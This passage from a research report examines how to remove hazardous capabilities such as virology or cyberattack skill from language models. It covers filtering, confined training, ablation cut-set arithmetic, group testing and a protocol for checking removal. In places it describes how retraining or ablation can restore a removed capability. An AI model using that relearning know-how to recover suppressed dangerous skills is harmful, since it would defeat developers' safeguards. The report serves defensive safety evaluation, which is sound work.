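A route can also form from hazardous text that the filter misses, and small fragments may be enough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from snatches of French in a few of its English training documents.

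They therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either ignored those tokens when updating the weights or replaced them with a placeholder. They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute when they replaced tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

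The advantage was smaller in relearning tests. The model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU-edited model to catch up with an unfiltered one, and the model with filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology, the neighbouring subject, but not on other sciences or the humanities.

### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

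Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Confined training keeps all the text and controls which weights learn from it.

The idea goes back to gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They added neurons to a network, directed what it learned from the unwanted text into those neurons, and deleted them after training. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they instead reserved 80 existing neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome".

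Deleting the neurons raised the loss on WMDP's biology text by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the model had also relied heavily on them for general text. After a short repair on web text and brief retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above on web text. The remaining difference suggests that the model had lost virology in particular, though retraining on two documents is a very weak test of relearning.

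Shilov and colleagues refined the method. In each layer they reserve some neurons and an attention head for the unwanted topic, and they treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text updates everything, as in ordinary training.

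After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Unlabelled text on the unwanted topic could still build a second route in the rest of the network. To measure this, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as this number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens, which here gives about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

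The low leakage is probably due to what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish, they help to predict unlabelled Spanish too. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so a second route for Spanish is less likely to form there. As evidence, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English did. However, the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

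In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Retraining took 350 steps to restore its performance on biology, compared with 50 for an RMU-edited model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles also took 350 steps. Confined training made learning everything else about 5–6% less efficient. The models in both tests are tiny by current standards and too small to give useful scores on WMDP, so the researchers could measure only how well they predicted text.

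### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended confined training to several topics and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted topic. A developer can train one model and switch modules on or off for different users, instead of training a separately filtered model for each combination of topics.

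In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each topic always updated that topic's module, and about half the time it also updated the shared weights. A second route could have formed in the shared weights, but switching a module off removed about as much of the topic as filtering did. The same was true in models with up to five billion parameters.

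The researchers measured removal by how much of an ordinary model's training would give the same performance on the topic, so a lower figure means more complete removal. When half of the training data had no labels, the figure was 60% with GRAM and 85% with filtering. GRAM worked better, but 60% is still high. A model can predict much of a specialist text from its general knowledge of language, and no form of confinement removes that knowledge. The researchers expect this effect to shrink with scale, because a larger share of what big models learn about a topic is specific to it.

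### Cost, damage and robustness

| Method | Cost | Other abilities | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDO | 60–80% of retraining in small tests | About 5% below the teacher at most in most small tests; MMLU 4.88% lower on the WMDP test | Close to filtering in small tests; less clear on WMDP |
| Filtering | A new training run for each version, plus the filter | No measured loss in unrelated subjects; slight loss in neighbouring ones | Up to 10,000 steps |
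| Confined training | One run for all versions, about 5–6% less efficient | Slight general loss | About the same as filtering, in models of up to 5 billion parameters |

The relearning tests in the last column differ greatly in strength. Roland and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by retraining all their 800-million-parameter models on the same half a million tokens per topic. The retraining reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt unlearning, while the filtered model and GRAM resisted it about equally well. They warn that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some capability even from a filtered model.

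The methods also differ in when the developer has to decide what to remove. UNDO can start from a finished model, so it suits dangerous capabilities that developers discover after training. Filtering and confined training require the developer to choose the topics before training begins.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company filtered cyberattack-related material out of the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

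The uncut version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of these, or about a sixth. Percentages can understate differences near the top of a scale, and in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the cuts removed more of the gain, about 27%. The released model kept most of its new hacking skill on both scales.

The most likely reason is that this skill depends heavily on general ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a plan, run tools and learn from failed attempts, all of which ordinary programming also requires. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model received much more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model trained this way can discover techniques that appear nowhere in its training data.

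But the cuts may also have come too late to test filtering properly. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Maier concludes that the two differ mainly in their later training. If so, whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks was still in the weights, and further training could have made that knowledge more useful even without new text on attacks. The filter may also have missed some material. Moonshot's three scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to tell how quickly retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points.

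K3's own low score may be an accidental example of distillation failing to transfer a skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would have contained few examples of the skill. This is conjecture, based partly on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, the jump from 33% to 81% shows that such a gap gives little protection once a developer trains the model further on related tasks.

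The Kimi result seems to conflict with the finding of Rathi and Radford, and of Roland and colleagues, that filtering works better in larger models. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Those two studies mainly tested how well a model predicts specialist text, which depends on names, facts and terms that it can't easily work out, but a model that can run code can work out an exploit by trial and error. *Deep Ignorance* likewise predicts that filtering will work best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data.

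When a skill draws on general ability, the problem is its overlap with other skills rather than a spare route that the developer overlooked. The units a model uses to write exploits may largely be the ones it uses to write and debug ordinary software. Cloud and colleagues argue that confined training could in principle isolate a narrower part of such a skill than filtering can, but they accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

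## How many units must be disabled together

The number of units a developer must disable together to remove a capability depends on how the units combine. For simple arrangements, basic arithmetic is enough to calculate it. Unless a sentence names a study, the derivations, counts and probabilities below are original to this report. They assume that a unit is either fully on or fully off, that the function either works or fails, and that repeating an ablation gives the same result.

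### Routes, thresholds and stages

Suppose a function has r routes that share no units, and any one of them is sufficient. An ablation stops the function only if it disables at least one unit in every route, so the smallest cut set has r units. If there are four routes, ablating any three or fewer units leaves at least one route intact, so the score is the same as after ablating irrelevant units.

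This holds for a pass-or-fail score, but on a graded scale, tests that disable fewer units can reveal backups that already contribute a little. Gong and colleagues used only single and double ablations in GPT-2 small to estimate each candidate head's growth in importance. They added up the head's pairwise interactions with the three name movers. These estimates ranked the eight documented backups almost as well (an AUC of 0.927) as removing all three name movers together (0.941). Testing heads in pairs was enough to find many of the backups, even though stopping the function requires disabling more than two heads.

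Some functions need several units out of a larger group. If any k of n units are sufficient, the function works as long as k remain and fails when only k − 1 do. The number that must go is therefore

n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1.

All n units must be disabled if any one of them can perform the function alone, but disabling one is enough if the function needs all n. The formula also covers functions spread thinly over many units. In the earlier example, a thousand neurons each add 0.006 logits to the right answer. Suppose the rest of the network gives a wrong answer a 2-logit lead. The network still gives the right answer as long as at least 334 of the neurons remain, so 667 must be disabled. Any 667 will do, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for a particular set.

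Many functions also have stages in series, each of which needs at least one working unit. Suppose three stages have 4, 2 and 6 interchangeable units. There are 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 routes through them, but every route uses one of the two units in the middle stage, so removing those two disables the function. Counting routes can therefore greatly overstate how many units must be removed.

Removing two units disables this function but leaves intact the other ten that hold parts of it. Retraining would only have to rebuild one middle unit, because the other two stages still work. Disabling the function requires removing only as many units as the smallest stage contains, while erasing every part of it requires removing all the units in every stage.

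The indirect-object circuit has a narrow stage of this kind. Removing the three name movers and eight backups together lowers GPT-2 small's margin by 1.30 logits, from 2.57. According to Gong and colleagues, removing the heads that make later heads attend less to the repeated name lowers it by 1.31. Wang and colleagues had identified only four of these heads. Removing four heads from an early stage therefore lowers the margin about as much as removing eleven from a later one, but it leaves in place all eleven heads that can copy the answer.

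### General wiring

Most networks are less regular than rows of routes or stages. Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives a more general rule that covers them. Each unit is represented as a point, with arrows to the units that use its output. If no arrow runs directly from the input to the output, the smallest number of units whose removal blocks every path between them equals the largest number of paths that share no units. In the three-stage example, at most two of the 48 routes can be chosen without sharing a unit, so the smallest cut set has two units.

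The theorem assumes that the function needs only one path. If the function needs k separate paths at once and the wiring allows p of them, the smallest cut set has p − k + 1 units, as in the threshold formula.

Residual connections raise the maximum number of units that might have to be disabled together. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, ignoring MLPs, there would be at most 12 separate paths if each layer could read only from the layer before it, and removing any one layer would cut them all. In a transformer, every head can read the original input from the residual stream and write directly to the final output. Each of the 144 heads is therefore a separate path, and cutting every path that runs through a head requires removing all of them. Even then, the residual stream itself still carries the input to the output.

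Disabling a real function probably takes far fewer removals than this, because not every available path carries the relevant information. In the indirect-object task, for example, a head that copies names is of little use without information from earlier heads about which name to ignore. The theorem is useful only if the experimenter includes just the connections that matter for the function, and identifying those connections usually takes many ablations.

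### One cut set or the smallest one

A set of units is sufficient if it can perform the function with everything else disabled. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that the smallest set of units that blocks the function when disabled is the smallest set containing at least one unit from every sufficient set, called a minimum hitting set. This rule doesn't require a wiring diagram. In the three-stage example, each of the 48 routes includes at least one of the two middle units.

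The proof requires monotonicity, meaning that adding units to a working set never breaks it. If that holds, an experimenter can find one minimal cut set with one test per unit, or 144 tests for 144 heads. The experimenter starts with every unit disabled and restores them one at a time, disabling a unit again if restoring it makes the function work. The units still disabled at the end form a minimal cut set, but not necessarily the smallest one. With the three stages, the procedure can end with 2, 4 or 6 disabled units, depending on the order of restoration.

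Finding the smallest set is much harder. The hitting-set problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often succeed in practice. The solver also needs a list of sufficient sets, which may be very long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied many questions about circuits, including how many units must be ablated to change a network's behaviour. They found that many of these questions are intractable and some can't even be approximated efficiently.

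Networks can also violate monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. One unit outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and the last always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units output 1, so the two matching pairs cancel out and its answer equals x₂. Ablating one of the x₁ units breaks the answer because the other is no longer cancelled, but ablating both restores it.

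Removing a single unit therefore stops this network from giving the right answer, but removing another can restore it. To ensure that no combination of the remaining units gives the right answer, the experimenter must remove at least three, such as the x₂ unit and both x₁ units. Something similar could happen in a language model, where some heads lower the logit of the right answer. If a test disables one of these heads along with a cut set, the model may still give the right answer, and the experimenter may miss the cut set.

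Hadad and colleagues used formal verification, which proves that a result holds for every input in a continuous range. In one comparison, circuits that passed tests on sampled inputs held throughout the range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the task. The verified circuits always held, but finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a third of a second for sampling. The networks were small image-recognition models, and the search for blocking sets stopped at three units, so this method can't yet determine how many units to disable in a large language model.

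### A reported threshold of eight heads

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports what looks like a sharp threshold in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8 when the prompt has a question-and-answer format, but answers correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the activity of attention heads in layer 10 from a correct run into a failing one. Copying any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads reportedly fixed the answer every time, while copying seven never did. If the same threshold applied to removal, 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 heads would have to be disabled.

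The paper doesn't support that number well. It tested repair, not removal. It also ran the reverse experiment, copying activity from a failing run into a correct one, but it reports only the transfer of the complete pattern. The results are also inconsistent. One figure shows each even head fixing the error alone in 100% of trials, while a table gives 0% for a single head. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no subset achieves even partial success.

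The paper's trial count also doesn't match its described method. It describes testing every combination of eight heads out of 16, 50 times each. There are 12,870 such combinations, so this would take 643,500 trials, but the paper reports just over 3,000 in total. Repeating each test would add little, because the model ran at temperature 0, which normally produces the same answer each time.

There is also little evidence that the result generalises. Of the five number pairs in the main text, two produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two. An appendix, however, reports success on four of five. The paper illustrates what a threshold would look like, but it isn't good evidence that this one exists.

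### Counting the tests

Testing every set of m units out of n takes

n! / (m! × (n − m)!)

ablations. The table applies this to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The times are extrapolations from Gong and colleagues' measurements on one graphics processor with 48 prompts, where ablating every head once took 2.9 seconds in GPT-2 small and 180 seconds in Llama.

| Heads per set | Sets in GPT-2 small | Time | Sets in Llama-3.1-8B | Time |
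|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours | 178 million | 1 year |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 4 days | 45.5 billion | 250 years |
| 11 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6 million years | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years |

The last row uses sets of eleven heads, the size of the documented group of name movers and backups. More processors would shorten these times, and a large developer could test every triple of heads in Llama. But no plausible amount of hardware would be enough to test every set of eleven, even in GPT-2 small.

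Smaller units create many more combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form 679 million pairs. Testing every pair would take about five months if each ablation took as long as it does for an attention head.

### Random samples

An experimenter can test a random sample of sets instead. If a share p of all sets of some size are cut sets, the chance that N random tests find none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

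p ≈ 3 / N,

so after N tests without a failure, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/N.

A small share can still be a large number of sets. If the function still works after disabling each of 10,000 random triples of heads in GPT-2 small, the upper limit on the share of triples that are cut sets is 0.03%, which allows about 146 cut sets among the 487,344 triples. If there were only one, the sample would have a 98% chance of missing it. Only a sample that covers every triple can show that there are none.

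In the yeast simulations by Deutscher and colleagues, about one in 15,000 sets of four genes was lethal. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 sets would have a 51% chance of containing no lethal ones, and finding at least one with 95% probability would take about 45,000 tests.

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how common cut sets are, but it is unreliable for certifying that a capability has no backup, because the last backup may be a single unit that appears in very few of the sampled sets.

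### Pooled ablation

Disabling many units in each test covers more sets. If an experimenter disables 36 of the 144 heads at random, the chance that a particular triple is among them is

(36 × 35 × 34) / (144 × 143 × 142) = 1.5%.

Each test therefore covers 7,140 triples. After N tests, the expected number of triples that have never been disabled together is 487,344 × (1 − 0.01465)^N. About 1,100 tests bring this below 0.05, which gives at least a 95% chance of covering every triple. At the speed above, that takes roughly 22 seconds.

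However, disabling a quarter of the heads damages everything else. The indirect-object circuit has 26 known heads, and a random pool of 36 would include six or seven of them on average, so the function may fail for reasons unrelated to the triple of interest.

The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical function that fails if it loses any one of ten essential heads. Only a test that leaves all ten active can reveal anything about larger cut sets.

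| Heads disabled per test | Tests to include every triple | Chance that a test spares all ten essential heads |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 36,000 | 41% |
| 36 | about 1,100 | 5% |
| 72 | about 120 | 0.07% |

The experimenter can avoid part of this problem by first ablating each head alone, which takes 144 tests, and leaving any essential heads out of the pools. But cut sets of two heads can cause the same problem, and so can the general damage from removing many heads that each matter slightly.

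Testing heads in pools becomes less effective as the cut sets (the sets of heads that must be disabled together) get larger. With 36 heads per test, it takes about 5,700 tests to include every set of four heads and about 620 million to include every set of eleven.

### Group testing and covering arrays

When disabling a pool of units stops the function, the result doesn't show which of those units were responsible. Group testing is the mathematics of finding them with as few tests as possible. In a medical laboratory, for example, technicians can mix many people's samples and test the mixture, then test people individually only if the mixture is positive. A positive mixture corresponds to a pool that stops the function when disabled.

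In standard group testing, a single infected sample makes a pool positive, which corresponds to units that each stop the function when disabled alone. With d such units among n, the number of tests grows roughly as d × log(n/d) if the experimenter can use the results of one batch to design the next. Finding five essential heads among 144 takes at least 29 tests. There are 481 million possible sets of five, and 28 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 268 million sets, while 29 can distinguish 537 million. A design that is fixed in advance and must work in every case needs many more tests, and the number grows almost as d².

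Backup routes need a different version of group testing, which *Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) introduced. In this version, a pool is positive only if it contains at least one item from each of m separate groups. If each group holds the units of one sufficient route, and each route needs all its units, then disabling a pool stops the function exactly when the pool is positive.

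Suppose there are three routes of four heads each in GPT-2 small. They have 4³ = 64 minimal cut sets, all of them triples. Counting the possible arrangements shows that identifying the routes takes at least 70 tests, far fewer than the 487,344 needed to try every triple. Bui and Scarlett give an adaptive method whose number of tests grows as

m² × log n + Σ sᵢ × log(n/sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of units in route i. The formula omits a constant multiplier, so it describes how the cost grows and not the exact number of tests.

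Choosing all the tests in advance takes more tests here too. For two routes of at most s units each, the number of tests in a fixed design that guarantees the right answer grows as s³ × log(n/s). If the experimenter knows the size of each route and accepts a 1% chance of error, two rounds of random pools reduce this growth to s × log n.

Cut sets that follow no such pattern can be much harder to find. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) shows that about s × ℓ × log₂ n adaptive tests are enough to find s hidden sets of at most ℓ units among n units, if s and ℓ are both small compared with n. Finding ten cut sets of up to three heads in GPT-2 small would take about 215 tests. But the number of tests needed in the worst case grows quickly with the number and size of the sets. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski and Hanguir, 2022) cites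 a lower bound of roughly (2s/ℓ)^(ℓ/2) tests, which is about 37 million for a thousand sets of up to six units.

Balkanski and Hanguir found that the number of tests needed grows much more slowly if the hidden sets don't overlap. Stages in series meet this condition, because each stage is a separate minimal cut set. Their method needs on the order of n × log⁵ n tests, which greatly reduces testing for very large networks but not for small ones. With base-2 logarithms and no constant multiplier, the formula gives 2.7 million tests for 144 heads, more than it would take to test every group of three heads.

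Software testers use a related tool called a covering array. An array of strength three is a list of tests in which every three units appear in all eight combinations of on and off. The experimenter can therefore compare the loss of a triple with the loss of each smaller part of it, although the other units differ from test to test. These arrays are surprisingly short. For pairs, N tests can cover at most

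(N − 1)! / (⌈N/2⌉! × (N − 1 − ⌈N/2⌉)!)

units, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. This means that 11 tests cover every pair among 144 heads. For triples, an array with 114 tests must exist, because that many random tests would leave fewer than one combination uncovered on average.

However, a random array disables about half the heads in each test. That may be acceptable for software settings or the 16 yeast transporters, which the cells can live without, but a language model missing half its heads would probably fail at almost everything. The group-testing bounds above have the same problem, because the best designs often use large pools. They also assume error-free tests and monotonicity. The bounds show that the number of possible sets isn't itself the main barrier, but they don't give a realistic number of tests for a language model.

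### Conditional screens

A conditional screen does less total damage by using what the experimenter already knows. After removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small, an experimenter needs 141 more ablations to test the remaining heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues note that an experimenter who later adds to the removed set can reuse CoAx's measurements from the intact model.

The experimenter can add the strongest candidate to the removed set and screen again. Going from three removed heads to eleven this way takes eight rounds and 141 + 140 + … + 134 = 1,100 conditional ablations, compared with 9.3 × 10¹⁵ for trying every set of eleven. However, the search follows only one path through the possible sets, so it is not guaranteed to find the best set of eleven.

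The experimenter can catch two silent backups that compensate for each other by testing the remaining heads in pairs. The 141 remaining heads form 9,870 pairs, which take just over three minutes to test in GPT-2 small. Each test disables five heads, the pair and the three already disabled, but testing every set of five would take about 49,000 times as many tests. Testing in pairs would still miss three silent backups that compensate for one another.

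Starting with the wrong set is more serious, and it made CoAx's ranking worse than chance. Further rounds would be unlikely to correct the mistake, because each one builds on the set the experimenter has already removed.

Even a correct start can lead to an unnecessarily large cut set. An experimenter who starts from the name movers will tend to find more heads that copy names, since those are the ones that compensate, and may never find the four earlier heads whose removal does as much damage as removing all eleven. To look for a smaller cut set, the experimenter would have to repeat the screen from a different stage of the circuit.

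### Missed backups

So far, the calculations have assumed that a screen finds every backup it tests. If it finds each one with probability s, and the detections are independent, the chance of finding all b backups is s^b. With m independent repeats, counting a backup as found if any repeat detects it, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − s)^m)^b.

The table gives the results for eight backups, the number documented in GPT-2 small.

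| Chance of finding each backup | All eight found in one screen | All eight found in three independent screens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 66% | 99.9% |

The first two rows are close to CoAx's performance, since its top eight heads included half of the documented backups and its top twenty included 78% on average. A screen that finds 80% of the eight backups misses 1.6 of them on average. If any one backup can sustain the capability alone, the capability survives when the screen misses even one.

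The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for real screens, because repeated screens tend to miss the same units. Gong and colleagues ran CoAx on four different samples of prompts, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 on average. About 85% of the heads on either of two top-eight lists appeared on both. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would therefore do little to find the missing backups.

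Changing the scoring method may help more. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the ratio of their effect after the removal to their effect before it, instead of the difference, and all eight documented backups ranked in the top twenty. The ratio can be unstable when the original effect is close to zero, as it is for a silent backup, and the researchers couldn't confirm the improvement in other models because they had no documented backups there. But the result shows that some of the misses came from the scoring and not from the backups themselves.

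Combining lists from several methods also adds false candidates. Even the ratio's top twenty contained twelve heads that weren't documented backups. Disabling all twenty along with the three name movers would remove 16% of the model's heads, so a loss of the capability might reflect general damage.

### Why no fixed number is enough

For any number q, a function with q + 1 separate sufficient routes keeps working when any q or fewer units are disabled. A rule such as "test all triples" therefore can't establish that an arbitrary capability is gone. If a function has a single essential unit, disabling that unit is enough to stop it, and requiring triples would add work without making the function any easier to stop.

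The order also depends on what counts as failure. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 11%, so three heads are enough if failure means losing a tenth of the margin. If it means losing half, removing the four earlier heads is enough. If it means accuracy falling to chance, which is 50% for a choice between two names, even removing all eleven name movers and backups isn't enough, because the model still gives the right name a higher probability 71% of the time.

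An experimenter can justify how many units to disable together only with evidence about the specific capability, such as how many separate routes earlier screens have found and whether any of the original margin remains after disabling them. If some margin remains, the search has to continue with larger groups of units.

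## A test protocol for a removed capability

Once a developer has removed a capability, ablating more of the network usually can't show whether any of it survives. Suppose that every unit either helps a function or does nothing, and that the lowest possible score is 0. With f(A) for the score when only the units in set A are working, this means

f(B) ≤ f(A) whenever A contains B.

If an edit lowers f(A) to 0, then f(B) is also 0 for every smaller set B. Further ablation therefore can't show whether the edit erased the whole capability or only one necessary stage. In the earlier three-stage example, once the two middle units are gone, ablating any of the ten intact units leaves f at 0.

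Knockouts are therefore useful for mapping backups before the removal, when they can still lower the model's score. After the removal, testers have to try to restore the capability.

| What the edit did | Score after the edit | After further ablation | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased every stage | Chance | Chance | Near chance |
| Erased one stage | Chance | Chance | Recovers |
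| Added a unit that masks the answer | Chance | Recovers if the ablation includes the masking unit | Recovers |

The last row breaks the assumption that units only help, which is why ablation can work there.

Restoring units one at a time also has a limitation, because Chen and colleagues proved that it can't find all the inputs to an AND gate. If an edit has erased two necessary stages, restoring only one of them won't bring the capability back. The test therefore also needs retraining, which can repair many parts at once.

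### Suppressor mutations

Geneticists have long studied how a lost function can return through a suppressor, a mutation that undoes the harm of an earlier mutation in another gene. Quanta Magazine's *Why Some Genetic Miscues Are Helpful* describes a damaged protein that still works a little but is usually destroyed by the cell's disposal system. A second mutation, in the disposal system, leaves the protein in place and keeps the cell alive, which shows that the function was still available but blocked by another part of the cell.

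Yeast cells need polarity, the ability to organise themselves around one side of the cell. In one yeast strain, deleting the gene *BEM1* nearly abolishes polarity, but deleting *BEM3* and *NRP1* as well restores it almost completely. *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* (Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that without *BEM1*, the rest of its pathway may interfere with other pathways that could do the same job. Deleting the two additional genes is similar to ablating masking units in a network. Because this rescue involves two further deletions, a restoration test should ablate some units in pairs.

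The rescued strain grows almost normally, but it depends on different genes. Kingma and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genome and found 883, or about 13%, whose loss affected the rescued strain differently from normal yeast. An edit could change a network's dependencies in the same way. The restoration test should therefore cover every unit, not only the backups the developer mapped in the original model.

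### Bypassing essential genes

In *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020) tested how often mutations let yeast survive without a gene it normally needs. They studied 728 genes, about 70% of yeast's essential genes. For each gene, they built strains that lacked the normal copy and survived on a heat-sensitive one. They then grew 100–150 million cells per strain at temperatures where this copy barely worked, so that any cell with a chance suppressor mutation would outgrow the rest. Finally, they removed the heat-sensitive copy to check whether these cells still needed the gene.

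Yeast could bypass 124 of the 728 genes, or 17%. About half of the suppressor mutations seemed to disable another gene, and about a third seemed to strengthen one or give it a new activity. Ablation can imitate only the disabling kind. If networks are similar, a test that only ablates units would miss at least about a third of the ways a network could recover the removed capability.

A failure to restore a function also means little unless the experimenter reports how extensively they searched. *Meta-analysis of dispensable essential genes and their interactions with bypass suppressors* compares this screen with an earlier one that followed single spores. The earlier screen mainly found rescues that involved extra or missing chromosomes, because the right point mutation is unlikely to arise in any one spore.

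Van Leeuwen and colleagues checked whether they had searched enough by plotting the number of bypassable genes they had found against the number of experiments. The curve had flattened, so testing more cells would have revealed few additional genes. A similar curve for the suppressors suggested that they had found only 65–70% of them. Showing that a function can return apparently takes less work than finding all the ways it can happen.

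But a flat curve doesn't prove that a search finds everything. Earlier work had reported 94 of the tested genes as bypassable, and the screen found only 64 of them. Eight of the 30 it missed came from studies of a different yeast strain, but that leaves 22, and more searching of the same kind would probably not have found many of them.

### Recovery by evolution

Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, gave yeast much longer to recover. They took 187 strains, each with one gene deletion that slowed its growth, and let four populations of each evolve for about 400 generations. They also evolved 22 populations of normal yeast as controls, because any yeast may adapt to laboratory conditions. The normal populations improved by 5% on average and the deletion strains by 23%. For 68% of the deletions, at least one of the four populations improved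 disproportionately compared with the controls.

The populations mostly found new ways to grow, and existing backups contributed little. Strains with a duplicate of the deleted gene were no more likely to recover than those without one, and in the sequenced evolved populations, extra copies of a duplicate clearly offset only one deletion. In most strains, the activity of only 10–30% of the affected genes moved significantly back towards normal.

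Maps of genetic interactions didn't predict these new ways either. According to *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact*, the map from pairwise screens classed most of the gene-disabling mutations in evolved strains as neutral and very few as beneficial. So a developer can't replace the restoration test with a good map of backups. Recovery after retraining also doesn't show that a backup took over.

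### Where the comparison is loose

| In yeast | In a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A suppressor disables a gene | Ablating a masking unit | The experimenter chooses each ablation, but mutations arise by chance |
| A suppressor strengthens or changes a gene | Retraining | Training follows the slope of the loss, so it finds useful changes much faster |
| Normal yeast evolves as a control | A never-trained model gets the same retraining | The normal yeast still has the gene, but the control model lacks the capability |

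The most important difference from yeast is that a model's retraining data can contain the missing knowledge. An evolving yeast population never receives a copy of its deleted gene, so any recovery must come from what it still has. A retrained model may be relearning the material, so the comparison with a never-trained model is essential. An edited weight can also return to its old value, unlike a deleted gene.

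### The steps

The protocol below combines these ideas with the screens described earlier.

1. Fix the questions, the capability measure and its chance level.
2. Map the backups in the original model with repeated conditional screens.
3. Remove the capability, then check the score and the abilities the model should keep.
4. Ablate units in the edited model and look for a rise in the score.
5. Retrain the edited model within a stated budget, and test it on material that the retraining didn't cover.
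6. Give the same retraining to a model that never trained on the material, and compare the results.
7. Pass or fail the edit by a rule written down before step 2.

### Measuring the chance level

A developer shouldn't assume the chance level. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models had forgotten particular records by measuring how well a score based on the model's loss separated deleted records from supposedly unseen ones, as an AUC. A model that had forgotten the records should give about 0.5. But when Gulati and Wunder retrained models from the same starting point without the records, the average AUC ranged from 0.122 to 0.474 across four combinations of model and dataset. On some of these combinations, a test that expected about 0.5 would have failed a model retrained without the records.

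Gulati and Wunder examined only one combination further, and found that the supposedly unseen records differed from the deleted ones in other ways. With a better-matched set, the retrained model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They accept a measure only if retrained models' AUC averages between 0.45 and 0.55, a range they fixed before their main runs. The equivalent check for a four-choice test is to run the questions on a never-trained model instead of assuming it would score 25%. The developer should also record the logit margin, since a weak backup can raise the margin while accuracy stays at chance.

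### Restoring the capability by ablation

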